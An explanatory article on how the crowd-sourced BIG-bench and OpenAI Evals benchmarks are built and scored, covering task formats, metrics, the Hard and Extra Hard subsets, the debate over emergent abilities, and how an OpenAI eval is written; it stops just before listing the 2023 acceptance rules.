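# BIG-bench and OpenAI Evals: how crowd-sourced AI benchmarks are built and which failures they reveal

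## What are BIG-bench and OpenAI Evals?

BIG-bench and OpenAI Evals are two public collections of tests for language models, the AI systems that read and write text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Outside contributors wrote much of the material in both. BIG-bench grew out of a research collaboration that formed in 2021 and 2022 and accepted task submissions from anyone. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, opened Evals to the public in March 2023 with a similar invitation, though Evals was more clearly tied to the company's own products.

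### Benchmarks, prompts and pull requests

A language model learns to predict the next word in a text. After enough training on text from the internet, it can translate, summarise, do some arithmetic and do much else that its developers never programmed, so they have to find out afterwards what it does well. One way is to type in a few questions and form an impression, which Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, considers unscientific and hard to scale. The standard alternative is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models.

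Suppose a benchmark includes this question: "Mara puts three coins in a jar, takes one out, then adds two more. How many coins are in the jar?" The person who wrote it also supplied a reference answer, 4. A script sends the question to the model and compares the reply with the reference answer. The model earns one point for a match and none otherwise. If the benchmark has 200 questions like this and the model gets 150 right, it scores 75%. Anyone can run the same script on a second model and compare the scores.

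That number depends on several small choices. A reply of "four coins" fails if the rule accepts only "4", even though the arithmetic is right. If each question offered four options, a model guessing at random would score about 25%, so a score of 30% would mean almost nothing. Kearns observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the ability itself, so a good result on mathematics problems is treated as evidence that a model can reason mathematically. A score on 200 questions about coins in jars is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

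The text around the question also matters. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps an instruction, but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the question. For example, it might show two other coin puzzles with their answers, then the one about Mara with the answer left blank. Nobody retrains the model on these examples, so it has to pick up the format and the task from the prompt alone. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) used BIG-bench results for prompts with zero, one, two, three and five solved examples, and they note that scores typically jump with the first example and climb more steadily after that.

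Few-shot prompts also make it much easier to accept tests from the public. Training a model on a task before testing it takes many examples. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains in its account of BIG-bench that a test that relies on prompts alone can yield a meaningful score from very few. One person with a good idea can therefore write a usable test in a weekend.

That person then needs a way to submit the test. BIG-bench and OpenAI Evals both use GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Contributors there usually submit work through a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared code repository. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the stages. The contributor makes a separate copy of the project, adds files to it and opens the request. Automated checks run on the new files, reviewers comment line by line, and the contributor revises until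 a maintainer merges the change into the project or rejects it. For a benchmark, the files contain questions, reference answers and a scoring rule, and the discussion about them stays on record.

Volunteers have continued to build test collections this way. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes groups of them adding tests to a repository called inspect_evals. Each volunteer writes a plan, has a manager and a peer review it, drafts a pull request, and then submits it with a report of the results. However, they port tests from published papers, whereas BIG-bench's organisers wanted new ones.

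### Why organisers asked strangers for tests

A small team tests only for the failures it thinks of. If five linguists write a benchmark, it will probably test a lot of grammar and little chess, so a model that is very bad at chess can still score well. A larger group of authors from more fields should miss fewer failures, if they don't all think alike.

According to the news report *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, BIG-bench's creators argued that well-known benchmarks such as SuperGLUE (language understanding), SQuAD2.0 (questions about a passage of text) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) concentrate on narrow skills. Meanwhile, they said, the newest models kept showing abilities that nobody had expected. A benchmark designed to test a known skill is poorly suited to revealing others.

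Benchmarks were also becoming obsolete quickly. *Multimodal Deep Learning* reports, for example, that models passed the human score on SuperGLUE less than 18 months after its release. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In response, the organisers created what they called a "living benchmark", keeping submissions open so that new tasks could arrive as old ones stopped being useful.

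Older benchmarks were also criticised for who supplied the answers. Many relied on paid or casual labellers who were not experts in the subject and had not written the task. Somebody who writes a task about Hindu mythology, for instance, is more likely to know what a correct answer looks like. Open submission also brought in tasks in a variety of languages other than English, which a small English-speaking team would have struggled to write.

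The organisers have to check outside contributors' submissions. BIG-bench's reviewers judged them against ten criteria, including that a task should make sense to humans and that a model should not be able to solve it by "memorizing the internet".

### BIG-bench

BIG-bench is short for the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark. The name refers to Alan Turing's "imitation game" of 1950, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. BIG-bench gives a separate score for each of 204 tasks, rather than a single verdict as in Turing's game.

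Kearns counts 450 BIG-bench authors from 132 institutions, and a contributor's own account in *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) gives the same figures. Synced's report on the original release in June 2022, *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench*, gives a lower number, presumably because the list grew before the final version of the paper came out in 2023. Work had begun by 2021, when participants gave talks at a workshop on very large language models at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference (*Contributed presentations by BIG-bench participants*, 2021). Teams from Google and OpenAI took part alongside academics and independent programmers, so OpenAI was involved in both BIG-bench and OpenAI Evals. The BIG-bench repository is in Google's GitHub account.

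The subjects include linguistics, mathematics, physics, childhood development, social bias and software. In some of the odder tasks, the model has to find the one move that wins a chess game, guess a film's title from a string of emojis, or play a role in a mock trial. The organisers wanted problems they believed were beyond the models of the time. They also gave the tasks to human raters so that the models' scores could be compared with human scores.

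BIG-bench's stated aims were to probe existing language models and to predict what later ones would be able to do. To make those predictions, researchers ran the same tasks on models of different sizes. Size is usually measured by the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, and these models ranged from millions of parameters to hundreds of billions. If scores on a task rise smoothly with size, researchers can extend the curve to predict how a model that nobody has built yet would score.

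To test the limits of such forecasting, Ye and colleagues gathered 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models and trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family, its size, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. On a random sample of held-back results, the predictions accounted for more than 95% of the variation in scores. They acknowledge that this test is easy, because the training data may include the same model's scores on the same task with one and three solved examples when the network has to predict its score with two. When they instead held back all the results of certain model families on certain tasks, the figure fell to 86%. They also found larger models harder to predict than smaller ones, which is a problem for the organisers' hopes because the models most worth forecasting are future, larger ones.

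### OpenAI Evals

OpenAI released Evals together with its GPT-4 model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced Evals on 14 March 2023 in a post that gHacks' *Everyone can aid in the improvement of GPT-4 with OpenAI Evals* (2023) reproduces. In its launch statement, OpenAI described Evals as software for creating and running benchmarks and inspecting a model's performance one example at a time. Each test, called an eval, consists of a dataset and a scoring method.

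OpenAI Evals had a more practical purpose than BIG-bench. OpenAI already used Evals while developing its models, to find shortcomings and catch regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one at something. The company expected customers to do the same. The payments company Stripe, for example, had used Evals alongside human checks to measure the accuracy of a GPT-powered documentation tool.

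OpenAI also hoped that Evals would become a way to share and crowd-source benchmarks covering a "maximally wide set of failure modes". A failure mode is a kind of error that recurs across many prompts, rather than a single mistake. For example, a model might repeatedly fail on stories like the one about Mara's coins, where somebody removes an item before adding others. An engineer can try to fix a recurring error like this. OpenAI invited everyone to test its models and submit the most interesting examples. It offered GPT-4 access for good ones and said its staff reviewed the evals when considering improvements to future models. Analytics India Magazine's *After Whisper, OpenAI Quietly Launches Evals* noted that the approach had precedents, including Meta's Dynabench and a University of Maryland platform, Break It, Build It, where researchers submitted models and users wrote examples to defeat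 them.

OpenAI published an eval of logic puzzles as an example for contributors. It contained ten prompts, all of which GPT-4 failed. Such a set is good evidence of a weakness, and engineers can use it to check whether the next model has overcome it. It does not measure how often GPT-4 fails at logic puzzles in general, because OpenAI picked the ten prompts for being failures. BIG-bench has a milder form of the same problem, since its reviewers favoured tasks that models at the time could not solve. Low initial scores in both collections therefore partly reflect how people chose the questions.

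| | BIG-bench | OpenAI Evals |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | A research collaboration of 132 institutions, with teams from Google and OpenAI among them | OpenAI |
| Date | Participants' talks in 2021; paper in June 2022 | 14 March 2023, alongside GPT-4 |
| Purpose | To measure what models can do and extrapolate what later ones will do | To find failures in OpenAI's models, catch regressions and let customers test their own products |
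| Who may contribute | Anyone, subject to peer review | Anyone, subject to review by OpenAI |
| What is public | The tasks, a smaller selection called BIG-bench Lite, the code, and scores for models and human raters | The code, and the datasets and scoring methods of contributed evals |

### Three things called "Evals"

OpenAI has used the name for more than one product, so news about one can easily be mistaken for news about another. The 2023 release had two parts, which OpenAI distinguishes in its introductory guide. One is the framework, which is software that runs on the user's own computer. The user types a command naming a model and an eval, and the program puts the questions to the model, scores the replies and prints a report. A company can write its own eval, such as one that checks whether a model turns plain English into correct database queries, and use the framework without contributing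 anything.

The other part is the registry, the public collection of evals in OpenAI's repository. It accepts outside contributions, so it is the part to compare with BIG-bench. Contributors agree to release their data and scoring code under the MIT licence, which lets others reuse the material freely. OpenAI also reserves the right to use the data to improve its services, so it could use a contributed test to develop the models the test was meant to evaluate.

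OpenAI's announcement *Model Distillation in the API* (1 October 2024) later introduced a hosted service, also called Evals, that let developers build and run tests on OpenAI's platform instead of writing scripts. In OpenAI's example, a developer wants a model to sort IT support tickets into hardware, software and other. The developer uploads tickets with the correct labels ("My monitor won't turn on!" is labelled hardware), and the platform runs the prompt on each ticket and reports how many of the model's answers match the labels. This shows a company whether its own prompt works, but the result is of little interest to anyone comparing models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the hosted service's dashboard and programming interface. The notice does not cover the public registry.

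## How is BIG-bench built, and what happened to its scores as models grew?

BIG-bench contributors wrote two kinds of task. The simpler kind is a list of inputs, each with a target answer, in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. BIG-bench's code handles the evaluation, so the contributor hardly has to program.

The other kind is a program written in Python. According to Synced, it can have the model continue a text, or it can calculate how likely the model is to produce a given answer. Programs suit tasks that can't be written out in advance because each prompt depends on the model's earlier replies, such as BIG-bench's version of twenty questions.

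Data files are easier to run, and some researchers used only those. DeepMind, an AI laboratory in the same group as Google, ran its Gopher model on BIG-bench in 2021, when the collection had more than 160 tasks. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, reports that the team kept only multiple-choice data files, then dropped tasks in other languages, tasks that test how models handle long texts, and a few more, which left 62. An average BIG-bench score from this period may therefore cover less than half of the collection, and scores in two papers may cover different tasks.

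### How an answer becomes a score

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In BIG-bench's multiple-choice setting, the scoring code uses these to calculate each option's probability and takes the most likely option as the model's answer, instead of having the model write one.

*Scaling Language Models* gives an example in which the model has to label sentences as causal, correlative or neutral. The prompt shows five labelled sentences, including "Drinking this tea calms my nerves" (causal) and "If Billy claps, the lights turn on" (correlative). It ends with an unlabelled one: "If I plant these seeds, tulips grow." Suppose the model gives "causal" a probability of 50%, "correlative" 40% and "neutral" 10%. The code records "causal", as it would if the probability were 98%, so the model earns the same point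 in both cases.

In the generative setting, the model writes its own answer. Under exact match, the strictest scoring rule, the answer earns a point only if it is identical to the target. The Gopher team avoided the generative setting because software can pick words from the model's probabilities in several ways, and a poor method can lower a good model's score.

Contributors could also choose other metrics. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) counts 39 that are the preferred metric for at least one task. Some can produce odd scores. For example, BLEU, designed for machine translation, checks how many runs of one to four words an answer shares with a reference. A three-word answer that matches the reference perfectly can still get zero because it contains no run of four words.

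### Putting different tasks on one scale

Averaging raw scores across tasks like these would be misleading. A model that guesses gets about 25% on four-option questions and about 0% on questions that need a written answer. *PoETa v2* (2025), a benchmark for Portuguese, points out that this model's average across one task of each kind would be 12.5%, which could be mistaken for a little knowledge.

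The usual remedy is to rescale each task before averaging. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give BIG-bench's formula:

normalised score = (raw score − low score) / (high score − low score)

If the low score is what guessing would earn and the high score is 100%, guessing gets a normalized score of 0% and a perfect model gets 100%. A raw score of 40% on four-option questions becomes (40 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 20%. A raw 60% on yes-or-no questions also becomes 20%. A raw 40% on written answers stays at 40%, because guessing would score 0%. A model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score.

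Researchers still have to choose the two limits. Longjohn and colleagues note that guessing provides a natural low score, but the right high score is less obvious. Some researchers skip the correction for guessing. Ye and colleagues, for instance, only converted scores to a range from 0 to 1. Readers need to know which method each paper used before they compare averages across papers.

### The Lite and Hard subsets

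Running more than 200 tasks on every new model is slow and expensive, so the organisers also released BIG-bench Lite, a subset of 24 tasks intended to represent the whole.

The compilers of BIG-bench Hard wanted tasks that models still found difficult, and *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists how they chose them. They removed tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human scores, as well as tasks that used any metric other than exact match or multiple choice. Finally, they removed every task on which the best model had beaten the average human rater, which left 23 tasks.

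Some of the 23 tasks test language and everyday knowledge, such as working out a date from a description. Others are closer to small computer programs, such as finding whether "not True or False" is true. Kearns lists 250 questions for most tasks, though one about a table of penguins has 146.

The name "Hard" needs two qualifications. The tasks had to be easy to score, so the set excludes difficult tasks with unusual metrics. The tasks in the set were hard only for models that had to answer directly. Models often do better when the prompt asks them to write out intermediate steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, report that on mathematical word problems the technique helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

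Neither subset is an ideal summary of the rest of the benchmark. Ye and colleagues found a set of tasks a third the size of BIG-bench Hard that predicted a new model's other scores just as well.

### Scores from GPT-3 to PaLM

BIG-bench's early results cover four model families, each in several sizes: OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, and Google's BIG-G and PaLM. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

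Average scores improved slowly as models grew. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* reports that with three solved examples in the prompt, BIG-G's accuracy on multiple-choice tasks rose from nearly 33% to around 42% as the model grew more than ten-thousandfold, from a few million parameters to over a hundred billion.

The Gopher results were more uneven. The largest version, with 280 billion parameters, came first on 41 of the 62 tasks. It scored 52.7% on identifying figures of speech, compared with 16.8% for the version with 7.1 billion parameters. Size made little difference on mathematics or on problems that need several steps in sequence. The largest model did worse than a smaller one on temporal sequences, a task about working out when somebody could have done something. The team concluded that size alone was unlikely to produce breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

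PaLM followed within months, and *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) reports that its average score on 58 BIG-bench tasks followed a log-linear trend, meaning that each tenfold increase in size added a similar number of points, with no sign of a plateau. Given five solved examples, the 540-billion-parameter model beat the average of the people who tried the same tasks. It also did better than chance on temporal sequences, which Wei and colleagues list among the tasks that no earlier model family had managed. The Gopher team's caution about reasoning was reasonable given its evidence, but a larger model soon made progress on at least this task.

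The average human rater did not set a very high standard. Raters could search the internet, but they averaged roughly 61% on multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, while the best model scored around 76% and the best rater 100%. No model beat the best rater on any task.

Scores on a few tasks fell as models grew. Wei and colleagues list five, four about social bias and one about recommending films. According to Synced's summary of the original results, bias often increased with model size when the context was ambiguous, but could decrease when it was clear.

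### Smooth and sudden improvement

The average score can rise steadily even when scores on individual tasks follow very different patterns. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that BIG-bench's organisers introduced two measures of how a task's score changes with model size. "Linearity" is high when the score improves steadily, and "breakthroughness" is high when it barely moves across the smaller models and then rises sharply.

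Schaeffer and colleagues reproduce a formula from BIG-bench for measuring sudden improvement, which divides the gap between the best and worst scores by the typical change from one model size to the next. The result is negative if the worst score comes after the best. Suppose five models of increasing size score 2, 12, 22, 32 and 42. The gap is 40 and the typical change is 10, so the result is 4. If they score 2, 3, 2, 3 and 42, the gap is still 40 but the typical change is 1, so the result is 40. It would be 40 whether the last model had really learned something or its score was a fluke.

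Wei and colleagues instead sorted the tasks by hand. Two of them examined the results for 210 tasks and labelled a task emergent if scores stayed near chance up to some model size and then rose well above chance. They listed 58 tasks as improving smoothly and 67 as emergent. Of the emergent tasks, 25 first rose above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA (the Google family on which BIG-G is based) and 42 with PaLM. No model did better than chance on another 45. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, often because the results were too noisy or unrelated to model size.

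The researchers found no clear pattern in which subjects produced emergent tasks. Tasks labeled "analogical reasoning" were often emergent, but those labeled "logical reasoning" were not unusually so. Arithmetic and mathematics had a lower share of emergent tasks than expected, even though arithmetic had supplied some of the first examples of emergence.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and they argue that nobody could therefore predict it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On a BIG-bench arithmetic task that includes three-digit addition, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. LaMDA did the same at 68 billion. The question interests people who work on AI safety because, if useful abilities can appear without warning, dangerous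 ones might too.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. They assume that a model's probability of getting a single token right improves smoothly as the model grows. Suppose an answer has five tokens and exact match requires all five to be correct. If each token independently has probability *p* of being right, the probability of a fully correct answer is *p*⁵.

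| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Going from 0.2 to 0.5 is the same improvement per token as going from 0.5 to 0.8, and each removes 1.5 errors from the average answer. But the first raises the exact-match score by 3 percentage points and the second by 30. On a graph of exact-match scores, the model would seem to learn nothing and then suddenly acquire the ability. A graph of wrong tokens would show steady progress. (In reality, a model's errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the calculation is only an approximation.)

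Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with a 3% chance of answering each question fully correctly will more often than not score zero on a 20-question test. It then appears to have no ability at all, although a test with thousands of questions would detect some.

Multiple-choice scoring can also create a jump. On a question with two options, a model gets no points if it gives the right option a probability of 49%, but a full point if it gives it 51%. The Brier score avoids this by measuring the squared difference between that probability and 1. The two probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.26 and 0.24, which reflects how little they differ.

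To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Exact-match scores jumped for the longer answers, but improvement was smooth when the researchers counted wrong tokens in the same outputs. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under exact match. The researchers then found that, in BIG-bench's published results, exact match and multiple choice accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

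The experiments that rescored the same outputs are the most convincing evidence, because only the metric changed. The 92% figure is weaker evidence. Exact match and multiple choice are very common ways to score a task, so many of the jumps would appear on tasks scored this way even if scoring had nothing to do with them. Interpreting the figure requires knowing what share of all the tasks used these metrics.

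Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. In six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they found that small models' probabilities for the correct answers rose while their scores stayed at chance. But on the three multiple-choice tasks among the six, the probabilities of wrong answers rose too, and the two separated only once models reached a certain size. A smooth rise in the probability of the right answer therefore doesn't prove that a small model was gradually learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

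They also rescored three written-answer tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and the similar ROUGE, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues respond with simulations in which both metrics fall sharply after a slight increase in the error rate per token. If they are right, these metrics were a poor choice for testing whether the scoring caused the jumps.

Later studies have found sudden changes that a different metric doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models during training on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. It tracked each model's error in predicting ordinary text rather than its size. Once that error fell below a certain level, performance began to improve, whether measured by accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score. *Mechanism and Emergence of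 Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve unless it has a minimum number of layers, the successive stages through which it processes a text. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output changed abruptly at the same moment.

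These three studies used other tests, so none of them shows that a particular jump in BIG-bench was real. Schaeffer and colleagues said that some reported emergent abilities appeared to be mirages, not that language models can't have them. They couldn't examine PaLM or Gopher directly because outsiders had no access to those models. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested.

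Scoring rules probably produced many of BIG-bench's jumps, though some abilities probably do have real thresholds. The disagreement is also partly about what people want from a score. A smooth metric is better for forecasting the next model because it shows progress that exact match hides. But people who need correct sums have good reason to care about exact match, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong.

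Model size did not reliably predict when a model would beat chance on a task. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason. Sudden jumps in scores may also be somewhat predictable. The network that Ye and colleagues trained to predict BIG-bench scores explained 94% of the variation on emergent tasks and 95% on the others. One of the tasks it predicted best was modified arithmetic, which Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent. But the network's training data included results for related models and prompts, so it may have learned from those where the jump was, which is much easier than predicting a jump that no model has yet made.

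### Saturation and BIG-Bench Extra Hard

The 23 Hard tasks were soon saturated. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models were scoring above 90% and that developers had stopped including the benchmark in their reports on new models.

Scores rose mainly because models improved, but Kazemi and colleagues also found weaknesses in the questions. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers, and another five had at most five, so guessing earned a respectable score. Some tasks could be solved with shortcuts. In a task about naming a shape from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever the straight-line command appeared three times. Questions were also short, averaging about 700 characters, and most needed only a few steps of reasoning. Contamination may have raised scores too, since the questions had been public for years.

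The team responded with BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. The object-counting task, for example, now uses a very long list with many distractions instead of a short one. In the original penguin task, the model answered simple questions about a small table. Now it gets a large table with some values missing and a separate list of those values, and it has to put them back to do a calculation. The new questions are about six times as long on average. Each task has 200 questions, except one that has 120.

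The researchers tested each draft task on two Google models, one general-purpose and one that reasons at length before answering, and kept revising the task to make it harder until both scored below 70%. For a task on true-or-false logic, they first made the expressions longer, but the score hardly changed because the model was turning each one into a line of Python code. They then replaced some of the "True" and "False" values with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python can't evaluate.

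Because this method targets the weaknesses of two particular models, comparing those models with others may be unfair, as Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge. The method also differs greatly from BIG-bench's original approach, which invited anyone to submit new tasks. Twenty researchers, nearly all at Google, put Extra Hard together and took several of its tasks from published datasets.

At release in February 2025, the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 9.8%, and the best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting, scored 44.8%. These figures are harmonic means, which fall sharply if a model does very badly on any task. A model with 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. The best scores in the two groups were 23.9% and 54.2% when measured as the share of all questions answered correctly. By that measure, the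 reasoning model DeepSeek R1 beat every general-purpose model, but its harmonic mean was only 6.8%, below Gemini 2.0 Flash's, partly because it scored zero on two tasks.

Some of those very low scores were worse than random guessing because several models kept generating text until it broke down and never gave a usable answer. These responses count as failures, but they reveal little about whether the models understood the questions.

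The reasoning models' advantage also depended heavily on the task, as a comparison of o3-mini with OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o shows:

| Task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a long list | 6.5% | 90.0% |
| Finding meeting times from several calendars | 0.0% | 68.5% |
| Judging causes | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Choosing the funniest cartoon caption | 23.0% | 16.0% |
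| Recognising sarcasm | 38.5% | 24.0% |

Reasoning at length helped most on problems with a definite procedure, such as counting, planning and arithmetic, and helped little with humour, sarcasm and common sense. A single average would have hidden this difference, which is a good reason to keep many different tasks in one benchmark.

These scores are for models from early 2025, and newer models have since replaced them all. Researchers were still using Extra Hard in September 2026, when *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) described even the strongest models' scores as "modest", though that may simply repeat the verdict from the benchmark's release. Hard went from beyond the reach of every model to nearly solved in under three years, so the 2025 scores don't show whether Extra Hard is still difficult for the best models of late 2026.

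## How is an OpenAI eval written, accepted and scored?

A basic OpenAI eval consists of two text files, and its author doesn't have to write any code. One file contains the questions and reference answers, and the other specifies how to score the replies. Most of the work is choosing good questions. In 2023, OpenAI's reviewers could reject an eval that ran without errors if GPT-4 answered too many of its questions correctly.

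### Writing the two files

Suppose somebody wants to turn the question about Mara's coins into an eval. The question goes into a JSONL file, in which each line is a separate piece of structured data:

```
{"input": "Mara puts three coins in a jar, takes one out, then adds two more. How many coins are in the jar? Reply with a number.", "ideal": "4"}
```

The "input" is the prompt, and the "ideal" is the reference answer or a list of acceptable answers, such as "4" and "four". In its build guide, OpenAI recommends splitting the prompt into chat messages, with general instructions in one and the user's question in another. The framework converts these to plain text for models that don't use a chat format. A finished eval would have many more lines, each with a different story about adding and removing things.

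The other file uses YAML, a plain-text format for settings, and registers the eval:

```
coin-jar:
  id: coin-jar.dev.v0
  description: Counting objects after some are removed and others added
  metrics: [accuracy]
coin-jar.dev.v0:
  class: evals.elsuite.basic.match:Match
  args:
    samples_jsonl: coin-jar/samples.jsonl
```

The top part names the eval and sets accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, as the metric to report. The lower part gives the location of the questions and the scoring class, in this case Match, which is the code that checks whether a reply is correct.

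The full name, coin-jar.dev.v0, also includes the portion of the data the eval uses ("dev", for development) and the eval's version ("v0"). An author who edits the questions should change the version. Otherwise, two people could run evals with the same name on the same model and get different scores because their questions differed.

This command runs the eval on GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of OpenAI's older models:

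```
oaieval gpt-3.5-turbo coin-jar
```

OpenAI's tutorial demonstrates a run with spider-sql, an existing eval in which the model turns English questions into database queries. The eval has 194 questions, and OpenAI ran 25 of them on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The run took about 15 seconds and reported 20 correct answers, for a score of 0.8. The framework also saved a log of the prompts and replies, so an author can check whether an answer marked incorrect was the model's mistake or the result of a bad question.

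Evals can contain bad questions, as examples in the same tutorial show. OpenAI suggests that authors save time by having GPT-4 write questions and answers, and it prints five that GPT-4 wrote about a database of cars. One question, about the average horsepower of cars made in the USA, appears twice. Two others, about European cars, have different wording but identical answers, so the five questions test only three different queries. The reference answer to the American question is also wrong, because it matches car ID numbers directly to manufacturer ID numbers, although the database connects cars to manufacturers through a separate list of models. A model that wrote the correct query could therefore be marked wrong.

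### Match, Includes and FuzzyMatch

The framework's basic scoring classes compare the text of the reply with the reference answer. Match accepts a reply that begins with the reference answer, and Includes accepts one that contains it anywhere. FuzzyMatch ignores capitals and punctuation and accepts the reply if either text contains the other. With "4" as the reference answer, they would score three possible replies as follows:

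| Scoring class | "4" | "There are 4 coins" | "40" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |
| Includes | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| FuzzyMatch | Correct | Correct | Correct |

All three accept the wrong answer "40", and Match rejects a full sentence that contains the right number. FuzzyMatch is useful when the reference answer is longer than it needs to be. If the reference is "four coins", it accepts the correct reply "four", but also the incorrect reply "coins".

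These errors matter less when the answer is long or distinctive. OpenAI's example is a question about the year Barack Obama was first elected president, with "2008" as the answer. Few wrong replies would contain that number by accident, though a model could still earn the point under Includes by writing "either 2004 or 2008".

The basic classes are fast and free, and they always give the same reply the same score. Eval writers can prevent many scoring errors by telling the model exactly how to present its answer. But the basic classes can't score a summary, a joke or an explanation, because good replies to the same prompt may share hardly any words.

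### Answers graded by a model

The framework can use a language model to grade answers to open-ended questions. In OpenAI's example, the model under test writes a joke, and the framework inserts it into a new prompt for the grading model, which has to judge whether the joke is funny. The grader must reason step by step and finish with "yes" or "no". If it finishes with "yes", the joke counts as a correct answer.

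The grader's instructions and the choices available to it go in a YAML file, so a model-graded eval needs no new code either. The framework comes with several sets of instructions. In one, called "fact", the grader compares a reply with a correct answer. In "closedqa", it judges a reply against stated criteria, and in "battle", it chooses between two replies. Authors can write their own instructions if none of these fits.

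Model graders make mistakes, so OpenAI advises authors to use the most capable model available, let it reason before it decides, and compare its decisions with human ones before running the eval on a large scale. OpenAI also recommends grading with a different model from the one being tested, for example using GPT-4 to grade GPT-3.5.

The spider-sql demonstration doesn't seem to follow that last piece of advice. The log lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as the only model in the run, so it apparently graded its own answers. The framework also didn't run any of the queries on a database to check whether they returned the right data. The grader only read them, and OpenAI warns in the eval's description that the grader may reject correct queries or accept incorrect ones. The score of 0.8 therefore means only that a model judged 20 of the 25 queries to be correct.

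OpenAI checks a grader with a second eval, called a meta-eval. People read a set of replies and record how the grader should judge each one. The meta-eval then measures how often the grader agrees with them. OpenAI's build guide includes a small example with jokes about fruit, which are labeled as funny just for the demonstration. In the guide, OpenAI recommends that contributors of model-graded evals also supply human labels. A good grader should have an agreement score close to 1.

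However, a grader's high agreement with human labels can mislead if most of the labels are the same. Suppose people judge 18 of 20 jokes unfunny. A grader that rejects every joke agrees with them 90% of the time, even though it can't recognise a funny one. An author would need to include plenty of good and bad replies and measure the grader's agreement on each group separately.

### Testing a whole system

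Many products built on language models do more than send one prompt and show the reply. A customer-service program might search a company's documents, put the relevant passages into a prompt, and use a second prompt to check the draft answer. Testing the model alone would miss faults in the search or the check.

OpenAI dealt with this through the Completion Function Protocol. A completion function receives a prompt and returns text, and the framework works the same way regardless of what happens in between. The function could be a single model or, according to a 2023 version of the project's introduction, a chain of prompts or an agent that uses tools. The author writes a small program that connects the system to the framework, and existing evals then run on it unchanged. For example, a company could run the same 100 questions on its model with and without the document search to see how much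 the search helps.

OpenAI later added solvers, which separate the test more clearly from the system taking it. The eval supplies a task description and the conversation so far, and the solver produces the response. One solver might pass everything straight to a model, while another might prompt the model to reason first, or sample several answers and choose the most common. This makes it easier to compare methods fairly, because the eval's author doesn't have to write instructions for a particular model into the questions. Solvers also suit tests that last for several turns, such as games, because they receive an updated description of the situation each turn.

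Both features make a score harder to interpret without further details, because a result for "GPT-4" could come from the model alone or from GPT-4 with a search engine and five attempts at each question.

### The acceptance rules in 2023

An eval that someone runs on their own computer doesn't have to meet any standard. To get it into the public registry, the author had to submit a pull request and fill in a form that set out OpenAI's rules. A 2023 pull request from the contributor hbVLMedia contains the rules as they were then.

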